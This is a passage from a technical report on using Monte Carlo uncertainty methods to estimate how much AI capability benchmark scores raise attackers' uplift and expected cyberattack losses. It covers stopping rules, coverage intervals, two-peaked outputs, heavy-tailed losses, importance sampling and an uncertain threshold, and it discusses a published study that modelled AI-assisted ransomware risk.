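| Above 0.60 | 0.13% | 11% | 40% |

Scores below 0.50, which are the best supported, contribute only a tenth of the estimate. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends more on the tail of the score's distribution, and on the curve between 0.50 and 0.65, than on anything near 0.45.

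The mean output is the right number for expected harm. If the largest possible uplift would add $1 billion a year to expected losses, and losses rise in proportion to uplift, the system adds $8.3 million a year on average. The median output is still 0.00055, and the output is as likely to be above it as below it, but using the median here would give $0.55 million a year.

### How many trials

OIML's edition gives two rules of thumb for choosing M in advance. A million trials will often give the length of a 95% interval correctly to one or two significant digits. M should also be at least 10,000 times 1/(1 − p), where p is the coverage probability, or 200,000 trials for a 95% interval and a million for a 99% interval. With a simple model, a million trials took a few seconds on a personal computer of the time, and sorting the outputs took longer than generating them.

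Neither rule guarantees accuracy, because the number of trials needed depends on the shape of the output distribution. The simulation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many trials. The standard errors for the system that scores 0.45 are as follows.

| Trials | Error in the estimate, 0.0083 | Error in the standard uncertainty, 0.038 | Error in the upper endpoint, 0.069 |
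|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 100,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |

10,000 trials give the output's standard uncertainty only to within 6.5%, because 40% of the variance comes from about 1 trial in 740. If the output were normally distributed, the same number of trials would give it to within 0.7%. Matching that precision here takes about 85 times as many trials.

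The analyst estimates an exceedance probability by counting the outputs above the limit and dividing by M. Rare events need many trials. The chance that users get more than half of the possible uplift is 1 in 740, so 10,000 trials produce an average of 13.5 such outputs, with a standard deviation of 3.7, or a relative error of 27%. A million trials reduce the relative error to under 3%.

Some models run too slowly for large numbers of trials. For these, OIML's edition suggests making 50 or 100 runs, using their average and standard deviation, and assuming a normal distribution for the output. This partly accounts for nonlinearity but is a poor choice for a threshold model. In the running example, there is an 87% chance that none of 100 draws exceeds 0.60, so the standard deviation would usually be far too small. Most score-to-uplift models are short formulas, so a million trials take very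 little computing time.

### Deciding when to stop

An analyst can keep running trials until the results stabilize, instead of fixing the number of trials, M, in advance. The Supplement's adaptive procedure does this in batches, normally of 10,000 trials for a 95% interval.

1. Decide how many significant digits of the standard uncertainty are meaningful, usually one or two.
2. Run at least two batches. From each, calculate the estimate, the standard uncertainty and both endpoints of the interval.
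3. For each of these four results, calculate s, the standard deviation of its average over the batches. With h batches, this is the standard deviation among the batch results divided by √h.
4. Use all the outputs so far to calculate the standard uncertainty, and set the tolerance δ to half a unit in its last meaningful digit.
5. If 2s is greater than δ for any of the four results, run another batch and repeat the test.
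6. Otherwise stop, and calculate the final results from all the trials together.

At 0.45, the standard uncertainty of 0.038 rounds to 0.04 at one significant digit, and δ is half a unit in that digit, or 0.005. The upper endpoint takes longest to settle and typically needs about three batches. After two batches, 2s is the difference between the two batch results, which can be small by chance. In this example, the program would stop at 20,000 trials roughly half the time, with the upper endpoint still uncertain by about 0.003.

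That is acceptable for the endpoint, but the tolerance of 0.005 is more than half of the estimate. The rule sets the tolerance for all four results from the standard uncertainty, which works for a length of 100 mm known to within 0.001 mm. When the standard uncertainty is more than four times the estimate, one significant digit is too coarse. Using two lowers δ to 0.0005 and takes about 300 batches, or three million trials.

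The number of trials needed also rises with the coverage probability, because fewer outputs fall near endpoints further out in the tails. In the Supplement's example of calibrating a gauge block, a metal block of precisely known length, the procedure took 530,000 trials for a 95% interval and 1.26 million for a 99% interval.

OIML's edition also gives a method, for a fixed M, to guard against an interval that is too short. With a million sorted outputs, the symmetric 95% interval runs from about the 25,000th to the 975,000th. Widening it to run from the 24,747th to the 975,254th gives an interval that contains at least 95% of the probability in at least 99% of such simulations. This adjustment accounts for random sampling error but not for error in the curve.

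### Symmetric and shortest intervals

To find the symmetric 95% interval, the analyst leaves out 2.5% of the sorted list at each end. To find the shortest 95% interval, the program slides a window containing 95% of the outputs along the list and keeps the position where its ends are closest together. Picking the shortest of many windows makes the result slightly too short. In a test with 100,000 draws from a rectangular distribution, the shortest intervals held 94.92% of the probability on average.

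The choice of interval makes a large difference for the system that scores 0.45. The symmetric interval runs from 0.000004 to 0.069. The shortest runs from practically zero to 0.033, less than half the length, because the outputs are most concentrated near zero. Nearly all of the 5% it leaves out is at the high end.

The usual argument for the shortest interval is that it contains the most probable value when the distribution has a single peak. Here that value is about 0.000001, which is of little interest. High values matter most when deciding whether a system is safe, and the shortest interval leaves out more of them than the symmetric interval does. The symmetric interval is therefore better, and an upper limit with a stated exceedance probability is clearer still. The analyst should name the interval reported, because the shortest 95% interval ends at 0.033 and the symmetric one at 0.069.

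### Checking the linear rule against the simulation

Supplement 1 provides a formal test for comparing the linear rule with the Monte Carlo method. The analyst calculates a coverage interval by each method, then compares the two lower endpoints and the two upper ones. If neither pair differs by more than the tolerance δ, the linear result passes. The simulation has to be more accurate than usual for this test, so its own tolerance is δ/5. That takes about 25 times as many trials, or roughly 740,000 at 0.45.

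| Case | Tolerance δ | Difference at the lower endpoint | Difference at the upper endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.02, S = 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.066 | Fail |
| w = 0.02, S = 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Fail |
| w = 0.20, S = 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.008 | Fail |
| w = 0.005, S = 0.45 | 0.005 | practically zero | 0.00003 | Pass |

The example's curve fails at both scores by more than a factor of ten, with each standard uncertainty taken to one significant digit.

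The wide curve, with w = 0.20, also fails, even though its slope hardly changes and the linear rule gives its mean and standard uncertainty almost exactly. The endpoints are off by up to a fifth of the standard uncertainty, which someone who needs the uplift only to the nearest few hundredths could reasonably accept. The strictness of the test also depends on how the standard uncertainty happens to round. A standard uncertainty of 0.094 rounds to 0.09 and gives a tolerance of 0.005, but 0.096 rounds to 0.1 and gives 0.05.

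The narrow curve, with w = 0.005, is a more serious problem. Its linear interval is practically a single point at zero, and 97.5% of the simulated outputs are below 0.00003, so the endpoints of the two intervals agree easily. But the simulated mean is 0.0016 and the standard uncertainty is 0.033, whereas the linear rule gives practically zero for both. The useless linear result passes because the test compares only the endpoints, and the probability of a large uplift lies beyond them. OIML's edition cautions that a pass applies only to the coverage probability used. With a threshold model, the analyst should also compare the estimates and standard uncertainties, which the simulation has already produced.

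### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the Monte Carlo method to estimate how AI changes the expected annual loss, in dollars, from nine kinds of attack. The attackers range from amateurs sending phishing emails to states engaged in espionage. Murray and seven of the co-authors work at SaferAI.

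Their procedure has six steps. They choose the scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose benchmarks to indicate what an AI system can do, estimate the factors again at different benchmark levels, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo. The four factors are the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage. The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage of an attack, from breaking in to encrypting the victim's files.

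For ransomware attacks on small firms, the baseline without AI is 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these best estimates gives $102 million of damage a year. The simulation replaces each estimate with a distribution.

An expert who supplies a distribution gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes this as a three-point estimate, a most likely value with an interval around it. The researchers then fit a beta distribution to each probability. For numbers of attackers and sums of money, they fit a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, its mean is

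μ = (a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose the cost of recovering from an attack had firm limits of $0.3 million and $1.5 million and a most likely value of $0.65 million. The mean would be $0.73 million, 13% above the most likely value. Multiplying most likely values therefore tends to understate a risk when the factors have long upper tails.

The benchmarks are Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Each factor depends on the hardest task that an AI system can solve in one of the two benchmarks. Experts give a separate estimate for each of five tasks per benchmark, so the score-to-uplift model consists of five points, each with a distribution, and doesn't require a formula for the curve.

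Murray and colleagues report results at two levels. One is the best performance of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI system solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is saturation, when a system can solve every task.

Nine human experts supplied estimates for the ransomware model of small firms. For the other eight models, the researchers used only estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-firm model, so their results can be compared with those of the human experts. The table shows some of the simulated experts' results for small firms, from 100,000 samples. Each cell gives the 5th percentile, the mode (the most probable value) and the 95th percentile.

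| Factor | Best AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 / 12.0 / 57.8 | 5.1 / 17.7 / 63.9 |
| Probability of gaining initial access | 0.18 / 0.66 / 0.93 | 0.25 / 0.77 / 0.92 |
| Probability of running malicious code | 0.10 / 0.61 / 0.92 | 0.23 / 0.60 / 0.90 |
| Probability of gaining higher privileges | 0.18 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.26 / 0.82 / 0.95 |
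| Recovery cost per attack ($ million) | 0.28 / 0.70 / 1.84 | 0.38 / 0.76 / 1.53 |

The spread within each column is much larger than the shift between columns. At the October 2025 level, the 95th percentile for the number of groups is 16 times the 5th, while saturation raises the mode by only 48%. Uncertainties compound when factors are multiplied. If the first four factors in the table were independent and roughly lognormal, the 95th percentile of their product would be about 70 times the 5th. Saturation raises the product of their modes by a factor of about 1.8. A product of modes is a crude measure, as Murray and colleagues warn, but the gap is wide enough for the comparison to hold.

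The models may still contain information about the effect of AI, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many groups there are to begin with, affects both columns in the same way. An analyst could estimate that effect on its own by using the same draw of the baseline in both calculations and looking at the distribution of the ratio.

### How the cyber models compare with Supplement 1

The work follows the core of the Supplement. It assigns a full distribution to every uncertain factor, runs complete sets of draws through the model, and takes percentiles of the outputs. The outputs can also give the probability of exceeding a threshold, as in the methodology paper's example of being 90% confident that expected annual damage is above $1 billion.

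The researchers also account for dependence between the factors. In each trial, they pick one expert at random and draw every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert gives each of the four factors a value of 1 and another gives each a value of 2. Using one expert for all four factors gives a product of 1 or 16, with a mean of 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each factor would mix the two opinions, lower the mean to 5.1 and make a product of 16 eight times less likely.

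The sample size is adequate by the Supplement's rule of thumb, which requires 100,000 trials for a 90% interval such as the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Murray and colleagues describe no stopping rule and give no simulation error, but with a spread this large, the simulation error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The more important omission is the uncertainty in the benchmark score. The simulation starts from the hardest task solved, and both sets of results hold it fixed, which is like keeping S at exactly 0.45 in the running example. Murray and colleagues point out that their model could use a distribution for the benchmark level instead. An analyst who gave one level a 70% chance and the next a 30% chance would only have to start each trial by drawing the level.

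The choice of summary also matters, because the mean and mode of a lopsided distribution can be very far apart. In the running example, the mode is about 0.000001 and the mean is 0.0083. The Supplement uses the mean as the estimate, but the table of factors gives modes. Murray and colleagues do use means in their charts of total risk, with bars covering the middle half of the distribution. For the human experts' estimates, the mean lies above the top of the bar. In the running example, the mean is also above the middle half of the distribution, which ends at 0.003.

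The human experts expected AI to raise total ransomware risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The choice of experts therefore matters more in this model than the difference between October 2025's AI and a system that solves every task. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

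In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their intervals also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from the narrower intervals.

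## Dealing with hard steps, two-peaked results and heavy tails

The Monte Carlo method works for many models where the linear rule fails, but it has its own conditions. Clause 5.10.1 of OIML's edition of Supplement 1 lists five, with notes explaining the purpose of each.

| Condition | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The model is continuous near the best estimates | All of them |
| The distribution function of the output is continuous and strictly increasing | Any coverage interval |
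| The output's density is continuous and has a single peak, rising before it and falling after it | The shortest coverage interval |
| The output has a finite mean and variance | The estimate and the standard uncertainty |
| The number of trials is large enough | All of them |

These conditions don't limit how steep the curve can be, so steepness alone doesn't violate them. But an uplift model with a hard step, or one whose final output is a heavy-tailed loss, can violate them, and the program will still print an estimate, a standard uncertainty and an interval without any warning.

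The continuity condition has the same weakness as the conditions for the linear rule, because a curve with a jump at 0.60 is still continuous near 0.45. It is also stricter than necessary, since the average of the simulated outputs converges to the right mean even if the model jumps. It matters more that the program calculates the model correctly wherever the draws land. OIML's edition calls for checking this several standard uncertainties away from the best estimates, but says it will be critical only occasionally. For the logistic curve in the running example it is always critical, because scores above 0.50 contribute 90% of the mean output.

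### A hard step produces only zeros and ones

With the hard step at 0.60 and S estimated at 0.45, a million trials give about 998,650 zeros and 1,350 ones. The 25,000th and 975,000th values in the sorted list are both zero, so the symmetric 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, but it contains 99.865% of the probability.

The distribution function breaks the second condition because it jumps at 0, stays flat and jumps again at 1. OIML's edition says to shift tied outputs by minute amounts until the sorted list is strictly increasing, and describes the need for this as exceedingly unlikely. Here the program would have to shift nearly a million values, and both ends of the interval would then be practically zero.

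The interval stays uninformative as the score rises.

| Estimate of S | Probability that S exceeds 0.60 | Symmetric 95% interval for the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.00135 | 0 to 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.023 | 0 to 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.036 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.69 | 0.964 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.977 | 1 to 1 |

When the score rises from 0.50 to 0.51, which is one more task solved out of a hundred, the interval grows from zero length to the whole range, though the risk has hardly changed. A small change in the coverage probability can cause the same jump. At a score of 0.45, the 99.7% interval runs from 0 to 0 and the 99.8% interval from 0 to 1. An analyst who sees either kind of jump, or a long sorted list with only two or three distinct values, is probably dealing with a step.

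The remedy is to report the exceedance probability. The step is three standard uncertainties above the estimate, so

Pr(S > 0.60) = 1 − Φ(3) = 0.00135,

where Φ is the distribution function of a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This number describes the whole output, because the mean equals it and the standard deviation follows from it. "A 1 in 740 chance of the full uplift, and otherwise none" is both shorter and clearer than an estimate with a standard uncertainty and an interval.

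The exceedance probability is useful for smooth curves too. The chance that users get more than half of the possible uplift is 0.135% for any rising curve that reaches one half at a score of 0.60, however wide the threshold. For other limits, the chance depends on the curve's shape. The logistic curve with w = 0.02 reaches one tenth at a score of 0.556, so the chance of exceeding one tenth is 1.7%, while for the hard step it is still 0.135%. The analyst therefore has to state which limit was chosen and why.

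An exceedance probability also depends on every assumption about the score, such as the independence of the tasks.

### Why a score near the threshold gives two peaks

For a system that scores 0.60, which is the threshold of the logistic curve, the simulated mean output is 0.50. But outputs close to 0.50 are less likely than outputs close to 0 or 1, so the mean does not imply that users probably get about half of the possible uplift.

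To see why, let Z = (S − T)/w. When the estimate of S equals T, Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = u(S)/w, which here is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. The output is Y = 1/(1 + e^(−Z)). Its density at y equals the density of Z at the matching value z, divided by the slope of the curve there, which is y(1 − y):

g(y) = exp(−z²/(2σ²)) / [σ√(2π) y(1 − y)], with z = ln(y/(1 − y)).

The exponential favours the middle, because scores near the estimate are the most probable. Dividing by the slope favours the ends, because the flat parts of the curve squeeze a wide range of scores into a narrow range of outputs. Taking the logarithm of g and differentiating with respect to z shows which effect wins:

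d(ln g)/dz = tanh(z/2) − z/σ².

The derivative is zero at z = 0, where the output is one half. Close to zero, tanh(z/2) is nearly z/2, so the derivative is nearly z(1/2 − 1/σ²). The density therefore has a single peak at the middle if σ² is below 2, but rises on both sides of the middle to form two peaks if σ² is above 2. When the input is centred on the midpoint, the condition for two peaks is σ > √2, or u(S) > 1.41w.

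In *Unit-log-symmetric models*, Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the same condition for a distribution they derive differently, as one lognormal quantity's share of the sum of two. They also prove that the mean and median are both exactly one half, which is the low point between the peaks when the density has two.

With σ = 2.5, the peaks are at outputs of 0.002 and 0.998, and the density at each is 5.7 times the density at 0.50. But the peaks are narrow, and a good deal of probability lies between them. The table shows how probability moves towards 0 and 1 as the threshold narrows, with S estimated at 0.60 and u(S) = 0.05 throughout.

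| Threshold width w | σ = u(S)/w | Peaks | Output below 0.1 | Output from 0.1 to 0.9 | Output above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | practically 0 | practically 100% | practically 0 |
| 0.04 | 1.25 | 1 | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 2 | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| 0.005 | 10 | 2 | 41% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.002 | 25 | 2 | 46% | 7% | 46% |
| Hard step | infinite | two values only | 50% | 0 | 50% |

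The mean is 0.50 in every row, so you can't use it to tell a system that almost certainly gives half of the possible uplift from one that gives all or nothing. It is still the right number for calculating expected harm if harm is proportional to uplift. But someone who relies on it to choose safeguards might prepare for a moderate problem when the real possibilities are no problem or a severe one.

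The result can have two peaks even when the score isn't exactly on the threshold. Repeating the derivation with Z centred elsewhere shows that, for w = 0.02 and u(S) = 0.05, any estimate of S between 0.544 and 0.656 gives two peaks. When Z is centred away from the midpoint, the mean output also depends on the spread. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, study the distribution that a logistic curve produces from a normal input, and note that no default method exists for finding its mean. In their example, Z is centred on 1, so the median output is 0.731 whatever the spread. The mean is 0.731 when σ is very small and 0.697 when σ = 1. With the running example's σ of 2.5, the mean would be about 0.63.

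Two peaks break the third condition, and the shortest 95% interval is then no longer unique. For the system on the threshold, the intervals from 0.000 to 0.984 and from 0.016 to 1.000 tie for shortest, so which one the program prints depends on random error in the simulation. The symmetric interval, from 0.007 to 0.993, doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show that outputs in the middle are the least likely.

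A histogram of the outputs usually shows the two peaks. In this example, the first and last of ten equal bins each hold 19% of the outputs, about three times as many as either of the middle two. The analyst can then report the probability of low, intermediate and high uplift, as in the table, instead of a mean with a standard uncertainty.

Better data can also merge the two peaks into one. At a score of 0.60, u(S) falls below 1.41w = 0.028 once the benchmark has about 300 independent tasks. The 95% interval for the uplift still runs from 0.06 to 0.94, so a single peak does not mean the uplift is known well.

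### Losses with infinite variance

The fourth condition fails when the last step of the model multiplies uplift by a loss with a heavy enough tail. For example, the Pareto loss from the earlier comparison, with a median of $1 million and a tail index α of 1.5, has a minimum m of $0.63 million and a mean of $1.89 million, but its variance is infinite. The usual rule that the error of a simulated mean shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2) assumes a finite variance, so it doesn't apply.

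The rate that replaces it follows from two properties of the Pareto distribution. Losses above x supply a share (m/x)^(α − 1) of the mean. And the largest of M draws is typically about m × M^(1/α), because a single draw has a 1 in M chance of exceeding that value. Putting the second expression in place of x gives

share of the mean beyond the typical largest draw = M^(−(α − 1)/α).

For α = 1.5, M trials typically miss the losses that supply a fraction M^(−1/3) of the mean, which is 4.6% for ten thousand trials and 1% for a million. The error in the simulated mean shrinks at the same rate, so one more correct digit takes 1,000 times as many trials instead of the usual 100. For α = 1.1, the exponent is −1/11, so a million trials typically miss 28% of the mean, and one more digit takes a hundred billion times as many trials.

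The errors are also lopsided. Most runs give a mean that is too low because they contain no enormous loss, while the few that contain one give a mean that is much too high. For α = 1.5 and large M, the mean is too low in about two runs out of three.

If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The simulated average grows without limit as trials are added, but slowly enough to look stable. With α = 0.9, the average over a million trials is typically only about three times the average over a thousand.

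People who simulate computer networks have faced this problem for decades, because file sizes and traffic bursts can have power-law tails, as *Long-Lasting Transient Conditions in Simulations with Heavy-Tailed Workloads* (1997) describes. The clearest symptom is a standard deviation that keeps rising as the number of trials grows. For α = 1.5, it roughly triples between a thousand trials and a million. Another symptom is that removing the largest draw changes the standard deviation substantially.

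### How the adaptive rule stops too early

The Supplement's adaptive procedure runs batches of trials until the results agree to within a tolerance. When losses have heavy tails, the batches may agree only because none of them has yet included a very large loss.

When α = 1.5, the losses have an infinite standard deviation, but two batches of 10,000 could still have standard deviations of $5.2 million and $5.6 million, with means and interval endpoints that also agree closely. The pooled losses would have a standard deviation of $5.4 million. Reporting this to one significant digit sets a tolerance of $0.5 million, and the batches differ by only $0.4 million, so the program stops and reports a standard uncertainty of $5 million.

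About one batch in 18 contains a loss above $2 billion. A third batch with a loss of that size would have had a standard deviation of at least $20 million, four times that of the others. The combined standard deviation would have risen to about $13 million, which rounds to $10 million to one significant digit, and the tolerance would have become $5 million, more than twice the mean. So a very large draw also loosens the test, because the procedure calculates the tolerance from the standard deviation.

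The factor of 2 in the stopping test is also a problem. OIML's edition justifies it by treating the batch averages as normally distributed, but averages of losses with infinite variance don't approach a normal distribution, however large the batches are.

A relative tolerance, such as 10% of the estimated mean, doesn't solve this. In *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, Wu and Kawai (2025) caution that such rules may stop too early if the simulated mean is disproportionately large compared with the simulated variance, as it is in a heavy-tailed sample before the first enormous loss. They also review stopping rules that rely on a known bound for the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight based on fourth powers, but a Pareto loss with α = 1.5 has no such bound.

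### What to report instead of the mean

Quantiles can still be estimated when tails are heavy, as OIML's edition notes for coverage intervals. The 97.5th percentile depends on how many draws lie above it, not on how far above. If the largest loss in the simulation were $300 billion instead of $300 million, the percentile would be the same. Its error therefore shrinks as M^(−1/2) even when the variance or the mean is infinite. *Using Quantile Estimates in Simulating Internet Queues with Pareto Service Times* (Fischer, Masi and colleagues, 2001) applies this approach to network traffic.

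The table gives exact values for three Pareto losses, each with a median of $1 million.

| Tail index α | Mean ($ million) | 97.5th percentile ($ million) | Share of the mean from losses above that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 29% |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 15 | 72% |
| 0.9 | infinite | 28 | – |

For α = 1.5, ten thousand trials give the percentile to within about 4%, and a million trials give it to within 0.4%. But a quantile doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. The last column shows that with α = 1.1, nearly three quarters of the expected loss comes from events beyond the upper end of the 95% interval. Someone responsible for the total cost, such as an insurer or a government, can't ignore those events just because the interval is easy to calculate.

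When the mean exists and matters, the analyst can often avoid simulating it. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on the other inputs, the expected annual loss is the expected number of successful attacks multiplied by the mean loss per attack. The analyst can simulate the number of successful attacks and calculate the mean loss as αm/(α − 1). This removes the error from simulating loss sizes, but not the uncertainty in α, to which the result is very sensitive.

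### Rare events and importance sampling

A result can have finite variance and still need an impractical number of trials. If an event has probability p, the relative error of its simulated frequency is

√((1 − p)/(pM)).

For p = 0.00135 and ten thousand trials, the formula gives the same 27% error as before. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 74,000 trials. These run quickly when the model is a one-line formula, but if each trial is a detailed one-minute simulation of an attack, they take 51 days run one after another. An event with a probability of one in a million would need about 100 million trials for the same 10% relative error.

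Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing more often from the region that matters and then correcting for having done so. For the hard step, the analyst can draw scores from a normal distribution centred on 0.60 instead of 0.45, with the same standard deviation of 0.05. About half of the draws then exceed the threshold. To correct for this, the program multiplies each output by a weight, which is the density of the score under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Here the weight is

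exp(4.5 − 3z), with z = (S − 0.45)/0.05.

A draw of 0.57 contributes nothing because its output is zero. A draw of 0.62 contributes 0.0033, and a draw of 0.70 contributes only 0.00003 because such a score is extremely unlikely under the original distribution. The average of the contributions estimates 0.00135. About 340 draws give a relative error of 10%, so the computation takes less than six hours instead of 51 days.

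The gain depends on choosing the new distribution well. Suppose a cautious analyst centres it on 0.80 to be sure of covering the dangerous region. The estimate would then usually be less than a fifth of the right answer, even though nearly every draw would exceed the threshold and the run would look very successful. This is because 83% of the probability of exceeding 0.60 belongs to scores between 0.600 and 0.625, and 340 draws have a 93% chance of including none of those. Reaching a relative error of 10% this way takes about eleven times as many trials as plain sampling. It helps to check whether one or two draws supply most of the total, which would make the estimate unreliable. Passing this check doesn't prove the estimate is reliable, because the draws that would dominate may not have occurred yet.

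A distribution that suits one result can also be useless for another. Draws centred on 0.60 would almost never include the low scores that determine the lower end of the output interval, so the analyst needs a separate ordinary run for the interval.

In principle, importance sampling can give the exact answer from a single draw. *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) gives the ideal distribution for estimating the mean of a Pareto quantity, which is another Pareto with its tail index lowered by 1. For α = 1.5, this means drawing losses from a Pareto with index 0.5, and each draw multiplied by its weight then equals exactly $1.89 million. However, the ideal distribution is different for every problem, and finding it takes as much knowledge as calculating the answer directly.

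### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers often need to know the probability, which may be very small, that a load exceeds a beam's strength. The first-order reliability method estimates it with very few trials by looking for the most probable combination of load and strength at which the two are equal.

1. Write a function that is positive when things are safe and negative when they are not. In the example, this is 0.60 − S.
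2. Re-express the inputs as independent normal quantities, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Find the point on the boundary between safe and unsafe that lies closest to the origin. Engineers call it the design point, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index, β.
4. Replace the boundary with a flat one through that point. The probability of crossing it is 1 − Φ(β).

With one input, the re-expressed score is (S − 0.45)/0.05. It reaches the boundary at 3, so β = 3 and the probability is 0.00135. This result is exact because the boundary is a single point, with no shape to approximate. The design point is a score of 0.60, where the successful importance sampler above was centred. In larger problems, analysts often centre the sampler on the design point.

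In the earlier sum of a measured score and an exponential shortfall D with a mean of 0.05, replacing D with a normal quantity bends the boundary into a curve. The point on it closest to the origin has a measured score of 0.486 and a shortfall of 0.114, so β = 1.46 and the method gives a probability of 7.2%. The exact probability is 8.2%. The method underestimates this because the boundary curves around the origin, which leaves some of the unsafe region on the safe side of the flat approximation.

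An error of a tenth matters little compared with the guess about D. The design point also identifies the combination to worry about, which is a measured score only slightly too low together with a shortfall about twice its expected size.

The method can fail much more seriously when there are several ways to cross the limit. Suppose any one of ten skills would be enough for a dangerous level of uplift, and each is estimated to be three standard uncertainties below its threshold, with independent errors. The chance that at least one exceeds its threshold is 1.3%. A search for the closest point finds only one of these ten ways and gives a probability of 0.135%. Importance sampling centred on that point tends to miss the other nine as well.

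The search for the closest point can also fail on a threshold curve, because it normally follows slopes. If the analyst defines the limit by the output, as f(S) = 0.5, the search starts at a score of 0.45 on the logistic curve, where the slope is 0.028. A straight line with that slope reaches 0.5 at a score of about 18.5, so the first step lands far beyond any possible score. With a hard step, the slope is zero and gives the search no direction. Defining the limit by the score, as S = 0.60, avoids both problems, but the analyst must know where the threshold is.

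## Handling doubt about the model itself

All the results so far put the threshold at exactly 0.60, but nobody knows where the threshold for a real threat lies. Supplement 1 doesn't address this, because it starts from a model that the analyst has already accepted. Metrologists usually have good grounds for accepting their models. According to *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* (Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues, 2026), the JCGM's vocabulary requires people to define a quantity well enough that the definition adds negligible uncertainty compared with the other components. In an uplift estimate, however, the model is usually the largest source of doubt.

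### An uncertain threshold

Suppose T has a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.10, and the curve is a hard step. Users gain if S exceeds T, so only the difference S − T matters. Its mean is −0.15 and its standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.112, so

Pr(S > T) = 1 − Φ(0.15/0.112) = 0.090.

With T fixed at 0.60, this probability was 0.00135, so allowing for doubt about T makes it 67 times as large. For the logistic curve with w = 0.02, allowing for the same doubt raises the mean output from 0.0083 to 0.10.

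The standard deviation of 0.10 is itself a guess. With 0.05, the probability would be 1.7%, and with 0.20 it would be 23%.

### Ignorance about one threshold, or differences between actors

That spread of 0.10 may reflect the analyst's uncertainty about a single threshold that applies to everyone. In that case, there is a 9% chance that every actor gains and a 91% chance that none does.

The actors may instead have different thresholds, normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The share of actors who gain at a score of S is then Φ((S − 0.60)/0.10), which is 6.7% at the best estimate of 0.45. Averaged over the uncertainty in the score, the share is 9.0%. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 30%, the shares at scores of 0.352 and 0.548.

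Most real cases are probably a mixture. In the middle row of the table, the analyst's uncertainty about the centre of the thresholds has a standard deviation of 0.08, and actors vary around that centre with a standard deviation of 0.06. The combined standard deviation is again 0.10.

| Meaning of the spread in T | Mean share who gain | 95% interval for the share | Chance that more than half gain |
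|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance about one threshold | 9.0% | 0 to 100% | 9.0% |
| A mixture | 9.0% | practically 0 to 72% | 5.6% |
| Differences between actors | 9.0% | 0.7% to 30% | 0.135% |

If there are 100 actors, the expected number who gain is nine in every row. But the chance that at least one gains is 9% in the first row and 94% in the last, assuming the actors' thresholds are independent. Differences between actors are therefore worse than ignorance about one threshold if a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, but the ignorance is worse if the main danger is that many attackers overwhelm the defenders.

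The two cases also differ in how much warning they give. If actors have different thresholds, a few of them gain before the rest, and people may notice their attacks while scores are still fairly low. If everyone has the same threshold, there may be no sign of trouble until a system passes it.

OIML's edition of Supplement 1 warns against interpreting a probability density as a frequency density. The spread between actors is a frequency distribution, so it belongs in the model's formula for the share of actors who gain. That share has a single value, even if it is poorly known, so it can be the output quantity.

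### Keeping the two apart with nested loops

A nested simulation has one loop inside another.

1. The outer loop draws a value for everything that is fixed but unknown. This always includes S. If all actors have the same threshold, it also includes T.
2. The inner loop keeps those values and draws many actors. If actors differ, each one gets a threshold of its own.
3. The program records the share of actors who gain, then returns to step 1.

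Five passes through the outer loop might look like this. The shared threshold is used only in the third column.

| Score S | Shared threshold | Share who gain if all have that threshold | Share who gain if thresholds differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.391 | 0.52 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.456 | 0.71 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 0.524 | 0.48 | 100% | 22% |
| 0.425 | 0.60 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.489 | 0.66 | 0 | 13% |

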